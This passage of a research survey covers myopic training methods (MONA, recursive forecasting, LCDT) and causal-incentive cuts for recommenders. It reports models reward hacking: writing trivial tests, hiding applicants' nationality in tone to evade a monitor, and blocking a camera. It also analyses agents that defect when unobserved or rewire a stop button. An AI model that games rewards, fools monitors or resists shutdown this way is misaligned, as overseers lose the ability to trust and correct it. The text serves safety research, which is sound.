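- a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂
- a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

MONA keeps the first path and replaces the other two with a₁ → s₁ → approval, where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The first action still affects s₂ and s₃, but r₂ and r₃ no longer count towards its score. By the path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later situation or reward. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require the designer to choose protected variables. Dropping the two paths also removes the credit for useful long-term effects, but the approval restores it where the overseer can foresee them.

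How much the approval restores depends on the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, the agent acts optimally. If it equals the long-run value under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much as the expert on average, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. MONA therefore wouldn't prevent sycophancy, and it might not prevent the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues found, because a single reply can be enough to deceive the person rating it.

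### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second language model rated whether the test cases were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the test cases it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases and poor code that passed them. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code did not influence how the model learned to write test cases. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

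In the second test, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an English applicant with concern. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and its score was about as high as a model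 could get without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid it. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the monitor probably didn't teach it to hide the information.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, for twice the reward. The approval for each action came from its calculated long-run value under a policy that behaves as intended. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the myopic agent less reliable. But even with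 a lot of noise, an agent that optimised over some intermediate number of steps performed well without blocking the camera.

An additional experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this during ordinary training but settled on normal bidding, as they also did under MONA, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent.

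### Where the approval comes from

The approval has to depend on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what does happen. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a version of the loan task that broke this rule. They passed each rewritten application to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and used the result as approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to the signal. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could still exploit another model's predictable reactions. Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval also separates feedback from the agent's action, but it does not by itself keep real outcomes out of the approval.

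Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a range of possible approvals. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, so the researchers generally prefer that the overseer judge how useful the action looks if the agent carries on. Delegating the judgement to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more strategies but carries a risk that traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why. Running the agent in an accurate simulator and rewarding the outcome removes most of the protection, and using outcomes from the real environment turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

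Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the calculated approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The first two rows below come from data the original researchers released for neural-network agents, and the third is the best of Heath's runs with learned approval.

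| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might teach it either the task or the hack. So far, the strong Camera Dropbox result depends on approval calculated from a policy already known to be good.

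### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn strategies whose value its overseer cannot foresee, including good ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, missing such moves would only make the agent play worse, because the reward is simply winning. Giving up such strategies is more worthwhile when the reward is a poor measure of what people want, as in the programming test, where MONA lowered the measured reward but improved the code.

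A compromise is to let the agent optimise over a few steps and use the approval for what comes after. Optimising over more steps usually makes the agent more capable and reward hacking more likely, but not always. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues construct a simple case in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A short-sighted agent can also complete the first half of a hack by chance, after which the second half is rewarded immediately. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a hack but doesn't rule it out.

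Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In the programming test, the model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that if developers trained many MONA agents and kept the ones with the highest total reward, that selection could favour multi-step hacks again.

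In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected this to change as systems became more capable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, cites the evaluator METR's finding that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. It also includes a test in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Instructions alone did not stop the cheating, but these figures don't show how much of it took several steps, which is the kind MONA is meant to prevent.

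### Long-term forecasts from short-sighted models

If myopic training makes a model care only about rewards that arrive soon after it answers, the model has no reason to forecast events months away accurately. It may instead write whatever looks convincing to the person or model grading it now. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) proposes splitting a long-range forecast into a chain of short-range ones.

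Suppose that in August someone wants a forecast of a November election. The model predicts its own September forecast. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the October forecast against the real result. If the model can foresee a mistake in its next forecast, it should also expect its later self to have an incentive to avoid it. Its best strategy at every stage is therefore to predict the election as well as it can.

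The scheme resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in which an agent adjusts its estimate of a situation's value towards its estimate for the next situation. However, Arun mainly aims to get a model to use forecasting skills it already has. The post explains the reasoning but reports no experiments.

Shared biases can build up along the chain. Suppose the model tends to add two percentage points to a candidate's chances and expects its later forecasts to do the same. If the evidence supports 50%, the October forecast will be 52%, the September forecast 54% and the August forecast 56%. Training can correct this, because each forecast misses the next one by a visible amount. The model also has to believe that the promised scoring will take place.

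The chain must end in a real outcome that the developers can measure and nobody can tamper with, which is the opposite of MONA's rule for approval. If the model predicts that other AIs will control its rewards by the time that outcome is measured, it may give the answers those AIs would reward. Arun therefore recommends the method for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. Arun also warns against training another AI to obtain favourable forecasts, since that AI could learn to tamper with the measurements.

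Recursive forecasting also brings back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. If voters see the August forecast, it can affect the campaign and therefore the September forecast, which is used to score it. Arun imagines several AI companies asking whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that they will speed up, each company reads this and speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast turns out to be accurate. Possible remedies include asking about a world without such forecasters, or building a model that ignores its influence on other agents' behaviour, but Arun thinks both would need changes to work here.

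## Cutting an agent's influence on all other decision-makers

The 2021 post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a way to build AI systems that have no reason to deceive anyone. It expresses doubt that deception can be defined precisely enough to forbid, so it offers a simpler rule that forbids deception along with some harmless behaviour. Under this rule, an agent plans as if its actions could not affect anyone else's decisions or its own later ones. If the agent sees no way to change what people do, it has nothing to gain by misleading them.

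LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. An LCDT agent does the same, but uses a causal model that leaves out its influence on other agents' decisions. Unlike a path-specific objective, LCDT doesn't require the designer to choose protected variables, but the model has to label which variables are decisions.

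### The rule and its prior

An LCDT agent chooses an action in five steps:

1. It starts from a causal diagram of its situation, with a label on every decision, whether its own or someone else's.
2. It finds every path from its current decision to any other decision.
3. It deletes the last arrow of each path, the one that enters the other decision.
4. It gives each of these decisions a fixed probability distribution to make up for the missing arrows.
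5. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in the resulting model.

The fourth step requires a prior over the agent's own action, which is a probability P(a) for each action a that it might take. The agent works out how the other person would respond to each action and averages the responses. In the simplest case, the probability that the other person makes choice d becomes

P′(d) = Σₐ P(a) · P(d | do(a)),

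which is the same whatever the agent does. Arrows that do not lie on a path from the agent's decision stay in place. Suppose a person decides whether to take an umbrella after looking at the sky and hearing the agent's forecast. The agent still expects the person to respond to the sky, but not to the forecast.

The rule deletes the last arrow of a path, not the first, so the agent still predicts its effects on everything that comes before the other decision. For example, a recommender would predict that the inflammatory post angers people, but not that their anger changes what they click.

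The agent deletes the arrows only when it makes a choice. At other times, it can learn exactly how people respond to it and keep that knowledge up to date. Koen Holtman, who related the rule to causal influence diagrams in a comment on the post, describes this as planning in a deliberately inaccurate model and then acting in the real world.

The post gives no method for calculating the prior but argues that it rarely matters. The prior can change the agent's choice only if the agent affects some outcome by a path with no decision on it, and another decision-maker, whose response the agent has averaged, also affects that outcome.

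One example is a paperclip factory that takes more than one step to build. Suppose laying the foundations costs 1 and a finished factory is worth 10. The agent's later self will finish the factory if it finds foundations, and will otherwise do nothing. Let p be the prior probability that the agent lays the foundations today. Under LCDT, the later self is expected to try to finish the factory with probability p, whatever the agent does now. Laying the foundations therefore scores 10p − 1. Doing nothing scores 0, because without foundations the factory can't be finished. The agent lays the foundations if it already thought the probability of doing so was above 0.1, and does nothing if it thought the probability was lower.

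LCDT therefore allows some long-term plans, even though it was proposed as a myopic decision theory. One commenter considered giving the agent a prior that it will do nothing after its current step. This would prevent plans like the factory, but the agent would also have no reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages.

### Three tests of the rule

Iterated imitation is one of a set of small decision problems used to test LCDT. An agent and a human each choose between two actions over several rounds, and the agent scores when the two choices match. The agent knows what the human will do in every round except the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent if the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, and otherwise chooses at random.

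Suppose there are three rounds, with a match worth 1 in each of the first two and 10 in the last. An agent that matches whenever it can gets 2 from the first two rounds and an average of 5 from the last, or 7 in total. An agent that fails on purpose gets nothing from the first two rounds and a guaranteed 10 from the last. An ordinary agent therefore fails on purpose, giving up points now to control what the human does later.

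LCDT deletes the arrows from the agent's early choices to the human's last choice and to the agent's own later choices. In the resulting model, deliberately failing in the first round loses 1 point and gains nothing, so the agent matches the human in both early rounds and averages 7 points. It could have won three more points only by controlling the human.

The other two tests concern approval. In one, the agent gives one of two answers, and a human reads it and awards 1 if it is the answer they wanted or 0 if it is not. The award is a human decision that comes after the agent's answer, so LCDT deletes the arrow from the answer to the award. With a uniform prior, both answers have an expected score of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them even if it knows which one the human wants.

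In the last test, a program compares the agent's answer with the one the human wants. No decision comes after the agent's answer, so there is no influence to cut. The right answer scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and the agent gives the right one. The two tests differ like an essay that a teacher marks and a multiple-choice paper that a machine checks.

This is a serious limitation. An LCDT agent that aimed for an overseer's approval, the signal that MONA relies on, would have no reason to prefer one action over another. The post acknowledges that such an agent could not even ask someone to open a door for it.

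The rule also does not make an agent well behaved. In another problem, the agent passes through situations that it cannot tell apart, first with an overseer and then without one. If it defects, it scores 1 with an overseer or 4 without one, and the run ends. If it cooperates, it scores nothing and moves on. With one situation of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p has an expected score of p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 5/8. An ordinary agent that fixed its policy in advance would therefore cooperate with probability 3/8, for the chance to defect without an overseer.

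An LCDT agent always defects, because it assumes that it cannot influence the overseer, and defecting is clearly better when there is no overseer. LCDT's designers prefer this because developers would see the defection during training and could correct it, whereas an agent that cooperated until it was no longer watched might fool them. The designers want an agent that misbehaves after release only if it also misbehaves in training.

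### The three posts again

In the three-post example, it seems natural to label both clicks as decisions, since a person makes them. The rule then deletes the arrow from the post to the first click and the arrow from the mood to the second click. A uniform prior gives each post a probability of one third. The chance of a first click becomes (0 + 0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.37, and the chance of a second click becomes (0.54 + 0.54 + 0.82) ÷ 3, or about 0.63, so every post scores 1.00.

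The agent no longer has a reason to rile people or to show them anything they like. A better prior doesn't help. If the agent were certain that it would show the tailored post, every post would score 1.14, so they would still tie. Any small difference in delivery effort would then decide which post the agent shows, and if the inflaming post took slightly less effort, the agent would show it to everyone.

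Suppose instead that the agent's model represents a click as the output of a mechanism whose inputs are a post and a mood. The diagram then contains no decisions except the agent's own, so LCDT deletes nothing and gives the same answer as ordinary causal decision theory. The inflaming post again scores highest, at 1.32. The table also shows the results when only one of the clicks is labelled a decision.

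| Clicks labelled as decisions | Inert post | Tailored post | Inflaming post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First only | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| Second only | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 1.14 | 1.32 |

The tailored post wins only if the second click has the label and the first doesn't. It then leads by 0.10, as it does under the path-specific objective. But the same person makes both clicks, so the only reason to label them differently is that this gives the answer we wanted. A recommender serves people and manipulates them in the same way, by affecting what they choose, so a rule that cuts all influence on choices cannot remove the manipulation and keep the service.

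A weaker rule, LCDT[N], lets influence pass through N decisions before it deletes any arrows. It is the original rule when N = 0 and approaches ordinary causal decision theory as N grows. With N = 1, the agent could seek a person's approval again. But each click is the first decision on its path from the post, so the agent would also go back to the inflammatory post. In iterated imitation, it would go back to failing on purpose.

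### Which variables count as decisions

The users in the three-post example are the same in every row of the table, and only the labels change. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that the rule permits an agent to deceive a person if the agent's model describes that person as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent. One commenter imagines a system that assumes it can never influence an agent, but finds inputs to some "biological neural nets" that happen to achieve its objective.

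*Discovering Agents* offers a test that could supply the labels. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. One of its examples is a mouse that runs to the side where it usually finds cheese. If someone moves the cheese and gives the mouse time to learn this, the mouse runs the other way, so its choice of direction is a decision. A thermostat is not an agent, because it carries on as before if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known what the heater would do. People usually pass the test, but most policies learned by reinforcement learning fail it once training has ended, although the training process passes. An LCDT agent that took its labels from this test would therefore leave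 people's decisions alone but might manipulate a frozen AI model that was monitoring it. The labels also depend on which variables are in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out a decision but includes the things that the decision affects, the test labels those things as decisions instead, and a coarser or finer diagram may reveal different agents or none.

"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" suggests that AI systems could learn from people which things to label as agents. A large language model may pick up the concept because it has to reproduce many texts that talk about agents. The paper also suggests training a system to copy how people attribute intentions to things, since people tend to see too many agents rather than too few. That would be the safer mistake, but a system that labelled a vending machine as an agent would see no point in putting money in, because it would assume it couldn't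 influence the machine.

### Rewired buttons and a burnt kite

Even with perfect labels, the rule protects only the decision itself. A commenter on the post imagined a person about to press one of two buttons and an agent that can swap the wires behind them. Suppose one button stops a machine and the other keeps it running. The agent gains 1 if the machine keeps running, and it expects the person to press "stop" nine times out of ten. Swapping the wires raises its expected score from 0.1 to 0.9. LCDT does not cut the path from the agent through the wires to the machine, because the person's decision is not on it.

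One of the authors replied that he had not thought of this case but would call it open misbehaviour, not deception. The agent assumes that nothing it does will change which button the person presses, so it has no reason to hide the wires, and its developers could catch it in training. The commenter agreed that the agent would not try to hide the swap, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal it either. If the developers keep correcting the tricks they notice, they may end up with an agent that uses only tricks they don't notice. The author accepted that LCDT provides no method for correcting a bad incentive after developers find it.

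Joe Collman, another participant in the discussion, raised a problem about actions that change what other people are able to do. Suppose a person is flying a kite, and the agent can either make small talk or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left or right while they have it, but can only gesture angrily if it is burnt. If the agent's prior assigns a 10% probability to burning the kite, then even after burning it, the agent must believe there is a 90% chance the person can still move it.

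Collman argued that this is common, because almost any action with real effects changes what somebody can do later. The agent must therefore either assume that its actions achieve nothing or plan with a self-contradictory model. In his example, the agent might be 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the person is still flying it.

Holtman replied that such a model would still give every action a score, because one can always calculate the result of a causal model, however odd its assumptions. He pictured the person miming, perhaps holding a string with no kite on it. But he agreed that a strange model can lead to useless or even dangerous actions. Evan Hubinger, one of LCDT's authors, accepted the contradiction. He said it arises only when the agent makes a choice, so it doesn't stop the agent from learning an accurate model of the world. He also thought the most promising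 uses of LCDT would not require the agent to change anyone's options.

Collman then suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same way regardless. This again did not worry Hubinger, because the agent would do it in training, where its developers could see it. But Collman noticed that two causal diagrams could describe the same computer and give different results. The agent sees a benefit if deletion leads directly to free space in the diagram, but not if deletion first affects the size of the later self and the model treats that size as part of a decision-maker.

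To fix this, Collman proposed adding a variable straight after the agent's action for the action's effects on everyone's future options, and treating that variable as a decision too. The kite would then survive the fire in every part of the model, so the contradiction would disappear. But the agent would also conclude that most of its actions do almost nothing, and Collman wasn't sure it could still be useful.

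### Simulating people

The main argument that LCDT could be useful is that predicting people does not require influencing them. In the simplest test, a human chooses one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent scores 1 if it makes the same choice. The human does not see what the agent does, so there is no arrow from the agent's decision to the human's for LCDT to delete. The agent picks the likelier action and matches the human three times in four, as an ordinary agent would.

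The agent could also imitate an imaginary person who has a great deal of help. HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is a thought experiment about a person who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers each question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The person can therefore split a hard question into easier ones and pass them to copies of themselves, who can split them further. This creates a hierarchy of advisers who are all the same human. The hierarchy would be far too large to run, so an agent that imitates HCH must work out its answers with less computation.

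An ordinary agent with this task may have an incentive to cheat if it can alter its own model of the people in the hierarchy. Suppose HCH would give one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If the agent alters its model so that the people always give the first answer, its expected score rises from 0.6 to 1. An LCDT agent treats these people as decision-makers, so it assumes that it can't change what they say. It therefore leaves the model alone and gives the more likely answer.

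A stricter variant of LCDT also deletes the arrows between the other decision-makers. It was rejected because the agent would then model each adviser as unable to influence the next and could not predict HCH at all.

An LCDT simulator may have to think about the distant future to predict a person who does so, but it has no plan of its own for that future. It also has no reason to make its users more predictable. If the person it imitates is deceptive, its answers will be deceptive too, but the simulator still gains nothing by hiding how it arrived at them. The authors hope this would make it easier to inspect than a neural network trained to give the same answers. A commenter doubted this, because the agent's causal model might contain HCH as a single opaque function. One of the authors replied that the diagram would at least show which part stood for the human, whereas in a neural network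 that information might be spread over all the parts.

Critics of this plan think it only moves the danger into whatever the agent imitates. Hubinger (evhub, 2021) debated this in the comments on his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system cannot design something with useful effects over hours or days unless some part of it reasons about those effects, and that it doesn't matter which part. Another participant added that deception and good planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so an imitator precise enough to copy one would also copy the other.

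evhub agreed that imitating a deceptive system produces deception, and answered that one should imitate something else. He did not think that HCH was dangerous, though he suspected that it wasn't capable enough for the most important tasks. LCDT's other author was less convinced that HCH would be free of deception.

Collman had found a further difficulty inside the simulator. To imitate people well, the simulator needs some internal process that gives the answers they would give. If this process behaves like a person in every respect, a good test for agents should label it an agent. The simulator then assumes that it cannot influence the process, and so misjudges any adjustment that works through the process. For example, it would predict no benefit from giving a simulated adviser more time to think.

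Hubinger called this a real concern but replied that the simulator would look for ways to calculate the answers without creating any agents. He thought this might well be safer, though there might be no efficient way to do it. Collman objected that one could represent a simulated person as many small parts, none of them an agent. One could do the same with a real person, and the rule would then protect nobody. He added that a simulator with no incentive to create agents might still create some by accident while improving its other parts.

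In the November debate, evhub described LCDT as a proof of concept that a system can devote all its abilities to imitation without any reason to deceive. He did not expect the final design to look much like LCDT, because LCDT requires the designer to specify what an agent is. He hoped to find a more natural kind of myopia that avoids this requirement.

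## Checking for influence that remains as a side effect

The cuts described so far change how an agent scores its actions, but the actions still have all their usual effects. So an agent with no reason to change a protected variable may still change it as a side effect.

In the original three-post example, 50% of users clicked the inflaming post in the first round. Suppose 70% click it instead, and nothing else changes. The path-specific objective still uses the moods that would follow the inert post.

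| Post | First-round clicks | Users riled | Path-specific score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Tailored | 0.6 | 10% | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Inflaming | 0.7 | 80% | 1.24 | 1.52 |

The path-specific agent now shows the inflaming post and angers 80% of users. It gains nothing from their anger, and it would show the same post if mood had no effect on clicks. But users are no better off than with the ordinary agent, which makes the same choice. The cut reduces the inflaming post's lead from 0.38 to 0.10, so the agent still chooses it.

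Mood is not stable here, because behaviour that isn't aimed at changing it still harms it. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the posts that most interest a user, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them.

Choosing a different baseline doesn't necessarily help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, someone named Derek wants above all to be a poet but is doing nothing about it, and he would come to hate it if he became one. An AI assistant that scores everything by Derek's original preferences encourages him to write. His preferences change, and he now rates his life at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original preferences. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the assistant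 gives the same result, since he would still have wanted to be a poet.

### Armstrong and Gorman's critique

A more serious worry is that the cut may fail to remove the incentive. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman criticise a design from Carey et al. (2020) that scores a recommender on the clicks it would have got if users' opinions had not changed. Their example is a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player and makes money when players buy weapons. A newcomer who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon made the difference and buy one. The protected variable is the newcomer's ranking of the weapons.

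Suppose the game sells two equally good swords, a longsword for 5 and a flashy sword for 20 (prices added here for illustration). Playing either opponent teaches the newcomer that swords are useful, but the newcomer overrates the flashy sword only after losing to it. If the score is calculated using the newcomer's original ranking of the swords, the newcomer should buy the cheaper one in both cases. The agent then scores 5 with either opponent, so it gains nothing by misleading anyone.

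Suppose an equally good mace, also for 20, replaces the flashy sword. A newcomer who loses to someone using a mace overrates maces, but also learns how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | What the newcomer learns to use | Newcomer's ranking | Newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equally good | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | 20 |

To score the opponent with the mace, the agent has to predict what a newcomer would pay if they had learned to use a mace but still thought the weapons were equally good. No such newcomer appears in the data, and at least two models fit the data perfectly. In one, purchases depend on the ranking, and the newcomer would pay 5. In another, purchases depend on skill, and the newcomer would pay 20, so the agent would choose the opponent with the mace, as it did before the cut. A model that gives skill a weight of w predicts 5 + 15w, so the agent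 chooses the opponent with the mace if w is even slightly above zero.

The problem comes from mutual information, which measures how much can be inferred about one variable from another. If the game uses each opponent half the time, a newcomer's ranking can be inferred exactly from their skill, so the two share one bit of information. In the example with two swords, every newcomer learns the same skill, so the mutual information is zero. More data from the same two matches would not help. The company would need to separate the variables, for example by teaching some newcomers to use a mace without making them lose to one.

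Real data might include a few players with the missing combination, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent might then choose everyone's opponents based on how artists behave.

In the comments, the researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, especially if the variable is statistically dependent on the utility. But they said the concept was meant to capture only what an agent might pursue as a means to its goal. To make this clearer, they renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives*. Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researchers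 accepted that there might be some subtleties.

The two sides seem to be describing different failures. If newcomers buy whatever they know how to use, the mace sale comes through skill, which the designer chose not to protect, so the cut has worked as defined and any change in the ranking is a side effect. But if newcomers buy whatever they rank highest, and the agent has wrongly learned that skill matters, its score rewards it for changing the ranking. The theorem about paths still holds, but it assumes that the model is correct, so a designer who learns the model from data can't be sure the incentive is gone.

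It is still unclear how common this is. Armstrong and Gorman expect it in most realistic cases where the variables share information, but they base this on an argument rather than measurements. Carey and Everitt later co-wrote the paper on path-specific objectives, which cites the critique and calls for more research on such side effects.

One response is to protect the newcomer's skill as well. Koen Holtman, who also commented on the post, pointed out that each additional protected variable makes the agent worse at selling things. He added that if this is the aim, choosing opponents at random would be simpler. Armstrong and Gorman prefer to build the counterfactual on a random future event that the agent can't influence, which shares no information with anything the agent does now. A counterfactual oracle's random erasures are similar. But a player's opinion of a mace is not a random future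 event, so this approach doesn't help with the original problem.

Holtman also gave an example where the cut does work. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as they ignore a suggestion. They click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after that.

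| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent shows posts about pandas, while one that ignores its influence on tastes shows posts about cats. But Holtman added that the agent can only choose from the posts it has. If all of them change people's opinions, the agent will too, whatever it shows.

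### Drift in the recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues used a recommender simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike to test how much influence remains after the cut. They kept its 10 types of user and 10 types of article but had each recommender make 10 recommendations per step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

The incentive to change users' preferences comes from the regular selection of the best recommenders, so the researchers applied the path-specific objective only to that step. They selected recommenders by how well each would have done with users whose preferences came from one of the three baselines. For comparison, they tried ordinary selection, context swapping (which moves recommenders between environments) and a policy that recommended articles at random.

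| Method | Drift in preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | The standard of comparison | The standard of comparison |
| Policy baseline | Slower, by slightly more than with the other two baselines | About the same |
| State baseline | Slower | About the same |
| Fixed-state baseline | Slower | About the same |
| Context swapping | Slower at first, but more in the end | Slower to improve, but higher in the end |
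| Random recommendations | Some drift | Does not learn |

None of the interventions noticeably affected how fast users' loyalty changed. This was the intended result, because the researchers had left loyalty unprotected.

Even random recommendations caused some drift, although a random policy has no incentives. As a simplified example, suppose a user is equally interested in ten topics, with a weight of 0.10 on each. Each article adds 0.003 to the weight of its topic, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. After 100 articles on one topic, its weight is about 0.33. If the 100 articles are spread evenly across the topics, every weight is still about 0.10. Random choices are rarely perfectly even, so they cause a little drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, so it causes much more drift, whether or not it has an incentive to.

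Context swapping had the same problem. By the end it made the recommenders more accurate, and the greater accuracy caused more drift.

The path-specific objective removed the drift that came from the incentive but left the drift that came from doing the job well. The simulation assumes this second kind of drift, so we can't infer from the result how unstable real preferences are. It is also hard to say how much of the remaining drift was harmful. This experiment has no "oracle" score, unlike the barging environment, because the researchers did not know what a good outcome for users' preferences would be.

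Carroll and colleagues found something similar in their 2022 simulation, where users were more predictable in some regions of preference space. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement had no incentive to plan for users' later preferences, but it still pushed users towards the same region as the long-term recommender did, though much less strongly. With random recommendations, the same users drifted towards the opposite region, so a random policy may be a poor stand-in for no influence.

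### Impact incentives

Carey defines an impact incentive to cover side effects as well as deliberate influence. It requires a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X(π), X(π′))] > c,

where X(π) is the value of X under π, and X(π′) is its value under the baseline with the same chance inputs. In other words, an agent can't do its job as well as possible without moving X away from where the baseline would have left it.

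A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility. The path to the utility doesn't have to go through X, as it does for an instrumental control incentive. For example, the agent can't gain by changing the log of posts shown, but the best choice of post may still change the log.

The proof is similar to the one for instrumental control incentives. If the decision has no path to X, then X is the same under every policy. If the decision has no path to any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. If both paths exist, we can have every variable on them copy the decision, as in the earlier proof. The only optimal choice then makes X equal to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 makes X equal to 0.

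Cutting the path from mood to the agent's score leaves the arrow from the real post to the real mood in place. The post also still affects the path-specific score through first-round clicks. The criterion therefore allows an impact incentive on mood, and the version with 70% first-round clicks has one.

The size of the remaining influence depends on how one measures distance. Suppose δ is 1 for a user whose mood differs from what it would have been after the inert post, and 0 otherwise. In both versions of the model that can't be distinguished by experiment, the inflaming post riles every user with a hidden number from 1 to 8. If the inert post riles only users with a 1, the inflaming post changes the mood of users with numbers from 2 to 8, who make up 70% of users. If the inert post riles only users with a 10, the inflaming post changes the mood of users with numbers from 1 to 8, who would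 have been calm, and of users with a 10, who would have been riled. Together they make up 90% of users.

Carey suggests avoiding this problem by comparing the overall distribution of moods under the two policies, which experiments can measure. The share of riled users rises from 10% to 80% in both cases. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper also defines influence by comparing distributions, in their case of a person's preferences over time with and without the AI. But comparing distributions can miss changes that cancel out. If a post riles 10% of users, and the inert post would have riled a different 10%, the post changes the mood of 20% of users without affecting the overall share.

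### Impact penalties

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual method for limiting an agent's side effects. The designer chooses a baseline, often one where the agent does nothing, and penalises departures from it.

Suppose each post is penalized by λ times how much it raises the chance that a user is riled, compared with the inert post. With a first-round click rate of 70%, the inflaming post scores 1.52 − 0.7λ, while the tailored post still scores 1.14. The tailored post scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.54.

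This threshold has two parts. Each extra riled user brings 0.4 clicks in the second round, so the first 0.4 of λ only cancels the agent's gain from making people angry. The other 0.14 cancels the inflaming post's first-round lead of 0.10, divided by the extra 70% of users it riles. A designer could combine the two methods by adding the penalty to the path-specific score. The cut has already removed the gain from anger, so the tailored post then wins once λ exceeds about 0.14.

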